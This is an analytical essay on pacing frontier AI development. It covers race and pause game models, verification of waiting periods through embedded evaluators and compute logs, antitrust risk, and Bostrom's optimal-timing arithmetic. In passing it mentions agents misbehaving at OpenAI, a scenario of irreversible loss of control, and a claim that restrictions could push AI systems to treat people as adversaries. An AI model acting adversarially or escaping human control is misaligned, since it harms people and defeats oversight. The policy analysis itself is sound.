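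Amodei thinks competition can also reward caution, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If a waiting period attracted good researchers in this way, a company that waited while its competitors did not would lose less than the table implies.

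Amodei concedes that this strategy works best for the leading company, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company can set an example from second place, and that Anthropic's version leads others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Losing a few recruits could plausibly persuade a rival to adopt a practice that takes little time or effort, but it seems less likely to persuade one to give up 114 days.

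### How long a leading country can pause alone

Governments face the same problem with foreign rivals. Gan models a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion initially accounts for 81% of the follower's progress.

When the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy. If its own research closes a fixed amount a of the gap each month, and diffusion closes a share δ of whatever gap G remains, it catches up after

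ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months.

If a developer with a six-month lead pauses, a follower that relies only on its own research would catch up in six months. A follower that gets about 80% of its progress from diffusion would need about 12 months, so the leader could pause for roughly twice as long as its lead suggests.

Gan's model assumes the 12 months. The figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which judged that the US lead over China was about four to eight months but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan then worked out how much diffusion those figures imply, an amount nobody has measured directly.

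A leader can keep its lead for longer by slowing down instead of stopping. In the model, it stays ahead if it puts at least 0.86% of its computing power into capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. At 0.86%, however, the follower ends up almost level, and the leader has no time left to respond to a surprise.

How much a pause by one country reduces the risk of catastrophe depends on when the danger from AI development ends. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. If the leader pauses for 12 months and spends them on safety research, the chance falls to 29%, but if it uses the freed computing power to serve customers instead, the chance falls only to 71%. These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country reaches AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, for instance because that country can defend against the other's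 AI. If the follower's development stays dangerous until it also reaches that level, the chance is 99% with a race and 94% with the 12-month safety pause.

One of Gan's results counts against a waiting period imposed by a single country. If the follower is ignored, a lag of a fixed number of months lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75% to 68%. But when the follower is racing, the lag raises the global risk from 80% to 87%, because it slows the leader most when AI is most capable and lets an incautious follower draw close at the most dangerous stage. If the follower remains dangerous after the leader finishes, the lag helps slightly, reducing the risk from 99% to 97%.

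That result applies more clearly to a nine-month lag than to a 60-day one. Gould and Bostock estimated that the 60-day wait would cause a total delay of 126 days, or about four months. This would erase the US lead if the low estimate of that lead is right, but not if the high one is, and a slower leader also gives the follower less to copy. The United States could probably require such a wait without losing first place, but its remaining lead would be small.

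### When a mutual pause stops holding

If both countries pause, neither falls behind, but each can gain by secretly breaking the agreement. In Gan's game, if inspectors find the secret program in time, the other country restarts its own and the cheater gets the racing payoff of 1.0. Otherwise, the cheater gets 3.2. Keeping the agreement yields 2.5, so cheating is no better on average when the chance of discovery in time is at least 32%.

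Inspectors must discover a secret program before the follower catches up with the paused leader. Both countries keep acquiring chips during the pause, so a secret program that starts later can catch up faster. Inspectors then have to work more intensively for the same chance of finding it in time, which raises the cost of monitoring. Each country agrees to pay this cost only while pausing is still worth more, after the cost is subtracted, than the 1.0 it would get from racing.

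| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

The payoff falls to 1.0 at month 18.9, and after that the agreement no longer holds voluntarily. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement never begins. If the leader needs two months to restart its research after a discovery, the agreement lasts until month 10.9. If both countries are required to do the same amount of safety research, it lasts until month 25.5, because cooperation becomes safer and so more valuable.

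These dates depend on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration. Those choices matter less to the finding that a pause gets harder to sustain as chips accumulate, even if neither side's AI improves. A treaty that also limited new chips would slow this down.

Greater fear of catastrophe can undermine an agreement to pause. When Gan replaces the game's mild risks with the scenario's 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, a leader that discovers the follower cheating would rather stay paused than join the race. Its threat to restart is therefore not believable, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes believable after about six months, once safety research has made a race less deadly, and the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

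### Whether the United States can afford to wait

Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Forethought, 2026) argues that the real US advantage over China is in chips, rather than a research lead of a few months. It estimates that the US has about nine times as much computing power as China. Dan Wang's *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, 2026) puts the ratio at about seven to one and the US lead in models at six to nine months.

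Parrack uses "pacing" to mean holding AI research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. He thinks this may slow the United States little or not at all. OpenAI's racing has already led to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and the company has notified more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents. A slower pace would also give companies time to protect their models, and a lead of a few months gives little advantage if China can steal the weights overnight.

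Computing power should also let the United States recover lost ground. Parrack estimates that a leading US lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The United States could also run more AI workers. On a scale where China has 1 unit of computing power and the United States has 9, if each country puts half a unit into research, the United States has 8.5 units left for deployment and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1.

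Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. One is that China might pool its computing power while US companies keep theirs separate. This worry has some force, because his ratio is much smaller for single labs than for whole countries. But he estimates that if China put half its computing power into research, each US lab could match that with a small fraction of its own.

Export controls might also fail during the slowdown. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarizes an estimate from an Astral Codex Ten essay that export policy could reduce the US advantage from 30:1 to 1.7:1. An advantage of 1.7:1 would make research only 1.3 times as fast, by the square-root rule that Parrack's figures imply. Rhodium Group, in *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), describes a choice between deal-making with China and strict enforcement of the controls, and considers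 a middle path more likely than either. Amodei wants to keep the controls and, according to Mowshowitz, supports three bills to tighten them. Anyone who defends pacing on Parrack's grounds almost has to take the same position.

Parrack still worries that the United States could lose its lead by accident. Part of his answer is that it could deploy about nine times as much AI as China even if their models were equally capable. That is reassuring if Chinese models only catch up, but less so if they become much better, because a larger number of weaker models might not make up the difference.

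Gan's model suggests that a nine-to-one advantage in chips, though real, allows a halt shorter than 12 months. The 12-month figure assumes that the follower does only as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would allow, whereas a nine-to-one ratio gives China about 11%. At 11%, with the same six-month lag, the follower would catch up with a halted leader in roughly eight or nine months, and a mutual pause would stop holding somewhere between month 2.5 and month 8.

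The AI Futures Project and Amodei draw different conclusions from the limited lead. Lifland writes that getting risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far more than the US lead allows, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have US companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

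Amodei rejects a full stop but thinks an extra year or two would help greatly. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how hard alignment is. The United States might be able to delay on its own if one year is enough. No plausible lead would cover ten years, so Lifland's conclusion follows if alignment takes that long.

Both sides assume that falling behind China would be very harmful. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts this danger more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, and why factories, energy and alliances would stop mattering. His question matters for the game because, with Gan's other numbers unchanged, racing against a rival that waits is better than waiting only if sole control is worth more than twice as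 much as everything else a country gains by surviving. Gan sets this value at four times as much and says no evidence guides the choice. If the true figure were below two, each side would prefer to wait as long as it trusted the other to wait, and reassurance would matter more than deterrence.

### Proposals for waiting together

Many employees of frontier AI companies want a shared slowdown to be possible. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The letter didn't call for an immediate slowdown or commit its signatories to a particular rule.

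*AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, describes a full agreement in which the United States and China decide in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips, and all training takes place in audited data centers. The five-year pause is much longer than any limit in Gan's main examples, so it would need cheaper monitoring, faster responses or stronger terms. The project also worries that unused chips would allow a very fast takeoff if the deal collapsed, and proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" as a safeguard.

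The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, proposed a stricter agreement in 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and ban research toward superintelligence until development could proceed safely. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners use them.

China also has to want a deal. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Anthropic expects cooperation on safety to be most likely if the United States first defends its advantage in chips. These positions are hard to combine with a simple mutual freeze, because a freeze would preserve the American lead and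 China would have to accept it.

### Checking that rivals wait

A company will find it easier to wait if it can verify that its rivals are waiting too. To verify a waiting period, someone has to establish when a model finished training and whether staff used it for capability research too soon. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable. These are outsiders who have ongoing, employee-like access, examine training as well as finished models, and report incidents. Anthropic has committed to hosting them regardless of what its rivals do, and has begun working with some.

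Evaluators can't watch every job on a company's chips, so they also need records. Dean and Larsen propose a log that would cover all of the company's chips, including idle ones, and label each job as capability research or something else. The company might publish the totals every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capability research. It would disclose this information where false statements carry penalties, such as in its financial reports, and a third party would audit the disclosure.

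Random samples make large-scale cheating risky. If a company mislabels 10% of the computing power in the sampled category, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one mislabeled project. If it mislabels 2%, the chance is 45% for one disclosure but about 95% over five disclosures. The auditor still has to recognize that the project is mislabeled, and capability research on chips outside the company may never appear in the log. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough against determined cheating, but think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%.

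Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's result about information suggests that the leader may take less care if companies publish how close they are to one another but no rule stops them from racing. Disclosure is safer when it comes with a binding limit.

Verification between countries is harder because a government can tamper with equipment or hide a data center. The AI Futures Project thinks that embedded auditors should be enough for domestic rules, but that an international agreement needs checks built into hardware, such as devices that monitor network traffic between chips.

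### Why companies may need the government

Rival companies take a legal risk if they agree to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among competitors to improve their products more slowly could be one. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would require government support, including a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety discussions.

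Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division for allegedly agreeing to slow down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on public statements instead of leaked documents and treats the essay as an offer. Two days after the essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company would not wait for an exemption or a law, and the next day a colleague confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, but they point out that no waiver exists and no agency ordered the companies to act.

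These are allegations, and safety discussions are not necessarily an agreement to slow down. But the suit seeks triple damages, which gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even useful talks. A company can adopt a 14-day wait without an agreement with anyone else. A law that requires every company to wait 60 days doesn't need one either, and it binds companies that would never have joined an agreement.

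### Who gains from a common delay

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine and that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was ahead in the race when Amodei made them, and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. Karpf also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's stock-market listing.

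Karpf's best argument is that the evaluators would have too little power and independence to check Anthropic. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks admit those supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator at Anthropic would work beside staff who earn far more, and might hope to join them. If the company's backers paid evaluators equally well, the evaluators would depend on the people they were supposed to check. Karpf expects a relationship like the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop Enron's fraud.

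METR's record only partly supports this fear. METR publicly criticized Anthropic's February risk report, which a captured auditor would have been unlikely to do. But it had no power to stop Anthropic from redacting evidence in a later assessment.

Karpf wrote before Amodei's November essay, which answers some of his complaints. Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company and to let the government block dangerous models. Mowshowitz adds that Amodei opposes weakening companies' liability for harm and wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas. So it is no longer accurate to say he wants the industry to regulate itself, though Anthropic still strongly influences which rules Congress considers.

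The objection that a common delay protects the leaders is harder to dismiss. Amodei himself lists among the benefits of coordinated pacing that it would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In the earlier example, a law that made both companies wait preserved the leader's 60-day advantage exactly. Companies might even profit, because they could spend less on research and sell more of their computing power to customers.

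Lawmakers could reduce this benefit by applying the wait only to models that advance the frontier. The leader would then lose 19 days with each model, and the company 60 days behind, which would not have to wait, would catch up by the fourth. But safety could suffer, because in both race models companies have the most to gain from breaking the rule when they are nearly equal.

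## The cost of the delay itself

A law that made every developer wait would keep companies from losing their lead to one another, but it would still delay the benefits of better AI. People would face the dangers of existing models for longer, and researchers would wait longer for safety tools that only a stronger model could build. If chips and ideas piled up during a halt, development could also jump ahead when the halt ended.

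### What later benefits are worth

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued both that delay does very little harm and that it does a great deal. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considers how many people could live if humanity settled other stars. By his most cautious estimate, each second of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

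Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, despite this apparent case for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years uses up almost none of the available time, whereas extinction would lose all of it. He therefore considers a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk (the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent loss) worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since one percent of a billion years is 10 million years. By that standard, the 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day waiting period would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

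This argument depends on counting people who do not exist yet. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts only people alive now. About 170,000 of them die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse aging. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. The second figure is the life expectancy of someone who always kept a healthy 20-year-old's risk of dying. If x is the chance that AI kills everyone, launching now gives a higher life expectancy than never launching when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

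Few people propose never launching, so the more useful model asks how long to wait while safety work reduces the risk. Write p for the risk today, r for the yearly rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ for the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). The best wait in years is

ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]/r,

or zero if this is negative. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results, among others:

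| Risk removed each year | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Fast safety progress makes a long wait unnecessary, while very slow progress usually makes waiting pointless.

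The model probably overstates the harm of a short delay. In the model, everyone has a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, but the actual toll of 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, is less than 1% of the world's population. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, waiting is worthwhile in the model only when the risk is above about 19%. With the actual death rate, that threshold falls to about 6%.

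During a 126-day delay, about 21 million people die, or 0.26% of the population. Someone who counts only existing people, and believes superintelligence would have saved all 21 million, should still accept the delay if it lowers the risk of extinction by about a quarter of a percentage point. That threshold is far higher than a ten-millionth of a point, but catching one serious error during the delay could plausibly meet it.

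### Whose lives and preferences count

Other ethical assumptions can change the best wait by years. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. If people discount the future at 3% a year, it grows to 11.3 years, because centuries of extra life then count for less. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best wait shrinks to 6.7 years. If people also value an extra year less when they already expect many, it is 8.4 years.

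Giving priority to the worst off favors an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and often less time left. The view that a person has had a full life by about 70 favors a later launch, because the young would then have the most to lose. Bostrom rejects that view because he thinks it confuses old age with the poor health and loneliness that often come with it.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations and most of what people want. He expects the average person would find it absurd to be asked whether they would accept even a 1% risk that AI kills everyone in exchange for a 1,000-year life. He also wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. A reply in the online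 discussion of Bostrom's paper defends its narrow focus as one part of a fuller ethical view, like one caucus in a "moral parliament".

Häggström's point about consent holds whichever lives one counts. Counting only people alive today is still useful as a demanding test, because if a delay lowers extinction risk enough to benefit them, counting future generations usually strengthens the case for it.

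Even people who count future generations equally should not wait forever, because humanity could die out from other causes in the meantime. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs this background risk against the risk of deploying AI. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

### More time with existing dangers

Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* distinguishes two sources of danger. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it accumulates every month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model, and it accumulates with each gain in capability, regardless of how fast the gain comes. A steady slowdown adds months of state hazard without reducing step hazard, so it makes a catastrophe more likely unless people use the time to learn how to make models safer.

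Gan represents that learning as a stock of safety knowledge, S, which protects against every later model:

monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S).

The main inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating coding to beating top experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of it. If the monthly hazards add up to H, the chance of losing control is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% chance means H = 1.386. Safety research normally gets 5% of computing power, and a month of it removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

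Suppose developers stop capability research for the first 12 months and give its half of the computing power to safety research. Because extra computing power has diminishing returns, learning goes only 2.16 times as fast. After a year, about 11% of the later hazard remains. The total hazard falls to 0.149, and the pause itself adds 0.011, because the model in use then is not very dangerous. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%.

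Late in development, after about month 16.7, each extra month of this kind of pause adds more risk than it removes, because the model in use is already very dangerous and little future hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

### Why the pause can still fail a monthly ceiling

The AI Futures Project has proposed a ceiling on the risk a company may run each month, with 1% as an example. Gan sets the ceiling at a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. In the scenario, three-quarters of the full-speed hazard falls in the last three months, and the monthly hazard peaks at 1.20. The 12-month pause reduces that peak to about 0.13, which is still more than twice the ceiling, even though the pause lowers total risk by 60 percentage points. Meeting the ceiling would take 17.2 months of learning, but Gan allows only 12, the estimated time a rival needs to catch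 up.

Developers could meet both limits by continuing the extra safety work after they restart. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so a company that restarts a year late can match its original pace with 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50%. If it uses the rest for safety, it stays under the ceiling and the chance of catastrophe falls to 2%, but customers get no service until month 30. Customers lose less service under a plan that starts with 7.5 months of pure safety research and then gives them 39% of computing power. That plan leaves an 8% risk, and customers lose 4.1% of the services they would have received over five years, but about half of what they would have received in the first two years.

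These results depend most on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan chose the 8.3% figure to fit the AI Futures Project's guess that strict outside risk assessment would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. If research were half as productive and the full-speed risk were still 75%, the same arithmetic would give a 38% risk after the pause. If it were a quarter as productive, the risk would be 56%.

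If safety research achieved nothing, a 21-month lag on the models used for research would raise the risk by 16.8 percentage points, because it slows development most when models are most dangerous. That lag is far longer than any waiting period now under discussion in Congress or at Anthropic, but it works the same way. The results also assume that early lessons keep protecting later models, and that the danger ends once AI surpasses top experts. The starting figure of 75% is high compared with the surveys Gan cites, in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5% to 10%.

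### Taking the computing power from customers

Developers can also expand safety research without delaying anything, by taking the computing power from customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan uses a similar scenario in which 50% of computing power goes to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers.

Gan limits the customers' loss to 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. If developers impose more of that loss early, so that the knowledge protects more of what follows, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% at full speed to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the full-speed risk is lower. For the same loss to customers, the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

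Who should give up the computing power depends on what customers gain when development finishes. If the chips used for capability research can serve customers immediately afterwards, customers lose a lot when development finishes late, so taking computing power from them now does less harm. If customers would end up with less than 63.5% of the total, capability research should give up some too.

That threshold depends on how much a research cut delays development, how much protection extra safety work provides, and how quickly customers' benefit from additional service diminishes. It also rises as society accepts a larger loss of services. Taking computing power from research becomes the better choice when capability research uses more than 64% of the total. Gan notes that, according to one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than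 serving paying customers, which favors taking from research.

A 51% chance of catastrophe is still terrible. Customer-funded safety work might help people find errors sooner, but it would do little to keep decisions reversible, because companies would keep building on them as fast as before.

### Safety tools that arrive late

Some safety work requires access to the model being delayed. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once researchers have the actual system, because they can examine it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own work. In one of his scenarios, safety work removes 5% of the risk per year before the system exists, 70% per year for the first 3.6 months afterwards, and 25% per year for the year after that. At those rates, safety work removes about as much risk in the first 3.6 months with the system as in seven years without it.

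The best pause once the system exists is then 3.6 months if the initial risk was 5%, and 1.3 years if it was 50%. Bostrom advises developers to reach the capability quickly and pause briefly before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

His rates are guesses, but his argument matters for deciding where to put a delay. Anthropic's postponement of pretraining delays everything its staff would learn from the next model by at least six weeks, while its 14-day waiting period doesn't delay that learning because safety work is exempt.

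Gan's model gives less reason to hurry toward stronger systems. Under its basic assumptions, a 12-month pause works best if it starts immediately. If research becomes three times as productive as models improve and half the knowledge is lost, the best start is month 9.2. Even in that case, pausing at the best time cuts the risk by 48 percentage points, only 3 more than pausing immediately.

### When a halt ends

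During a halt, companies may keep buying chips and researchers may keep finding better algorithms. Bostrom warns that this could lead to explosive progress afterwards, which would be riskier than steady development. People would also have had no chance to adapt to the intermediate systems. For reasons like these, Leicht considers it a blunder to halt AI and resume later from a worse position (*Putting Pacing Into Practice*, 2026). He finds pacing more promising, because developers would speed up or slow down depending on how well society was coping.

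In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples during a one-year halt, so research restarts at twice the speed. Even if nobody learns anything during the halt, a 12-month halt at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. The early model does little harm during that time, and faster progress afterward shortens the time people spend with each of the dangerous models that follow. A halt that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk.

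That result assumes a step up in capability is equally dangerous at any speed. If rushed steps are more dangerous, for instance because nobody has time to examine each model, the jump could add more risk than it removes. The case for waiting periods is based on this same concern about rushing, so the result offers little reassurance about the jump.

A rule for ending a halt could limit the jump by restricting how much computing power returns to research. After a one-year halt, 12.5% of the computing power would be enough to resume the original pace. Waiting periods create much less potential for a jump, because the chips stay in use.

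### Reviews that become formalities

The safety gains in these models depend on people using the delay well. Suppose 5% of an AI's safety judgments are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of the errors. Then only about one delay in 33 changes a decision. A team that reviews one judgment a month would catch an error about once every three years. Meanwhile, managers would see dozens of delays with no visible result. They might assign weaker reviewers or make plans that assume approval. Reviewers would then catch fewer errors, which would make the delays look even less useful.

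Mandatory review can decay into what Bostrom calls "safety theater", rules that add cost and paperwork without reducing the real risks. A company could check for this by planting known errors among the judgments it sends for review. If reviewers stopped finding them, the company should improve the review or drop the delay.

Longer pauses can also create bad incentives. In the online dialogue *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, Anima Labs contributor antra argues to an advocate of a pause that cheating would be unusually attractive, because a secret AI system is useful to its owner every day, whereas a secret weapon is of little use until others know about it. Antra also argues that a pause would give small teams a reason to do capability research, which they have little reason to do now because the market expects the big labs to get there first. Antra further thinks that politics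 would make a pause nearly impossible to end, and that heavy restrictions could push AI systems to treat people as adversaries.

Antra doubts that limits on training could last more than three or four years without someone cheating. The advocate became more wary of a pause but replied that planning in advance could avoid many of the bad incentives. The conversation was casual, with little evidence for its forecasts, and most of them concern halts that last for years, while a 60-day wait gives a black market little time to form.

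A waiting period can also be hard to end, since Amodei's proposed law would let an agency lengthen it. Bostrom describes how a pause could become permanent without anyone choosing that. Whenever the launch date arrived, the people in charge could decide "not today", for reasons that would seem just as good the next time. He sees less danger of this when a leading developer pauses alone, because its pause ends when a competitor catches up.

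### Whether slower development can arrive sooner

Pacing might even save time. Rao (2026) makes this claim in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists the opposite claim, that progress is smoother when capability research moves fast, among the arguments against slowing down. Care can save time if the main interruptions are accidents that force developers to stop, but steady speed is smoother if the main problem is a jump in progress after a halt.

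OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 give Rao's claim some support. If a new model makes research 1.46 times as fast, a 14-day wait sets research back by about 4.4 days. A 40% chance of preventing an 11-day stoppage like the one in September would make up for that delay. A 60-day wait sets research back by about 19 days, so it would have to prevent a longer setback, such as having to retrain a large model.

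But neither of OpenAI's pauses clearly resulted from using a finished model for research too soon. Better containment before training would have been more likely than a waiting period afterwards to prevent them. Rao's claim is therefore more plausible as an argument for careful preparation than for a fixed wait.

### Long waits and frequent waits

Four 15-day waits and one 60-day wait hold models back for the same total time, but they don't have the same costs.

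| Cost | Longer waits | More frequent waits |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits arrive later | Grows | Grows, as the delays add up |
| Exposure to existing dangers | Grows, fastest when the models in use are powerful | Grows with the total delay |
| Safety tools arrive late | Grows, unless safety work is exempt | Grows with each model held back |
| Jump in capability afterwards | Grows as chips and ideas accumulate | Little change if each wait is short |
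| Difficulty of ending the restriction | Grows | Little change |
| Work of preparing evidence and logs | Little change | Grows with each review |
| Reviews become formalities | Little change | Grows as uneventful reviews pile up |
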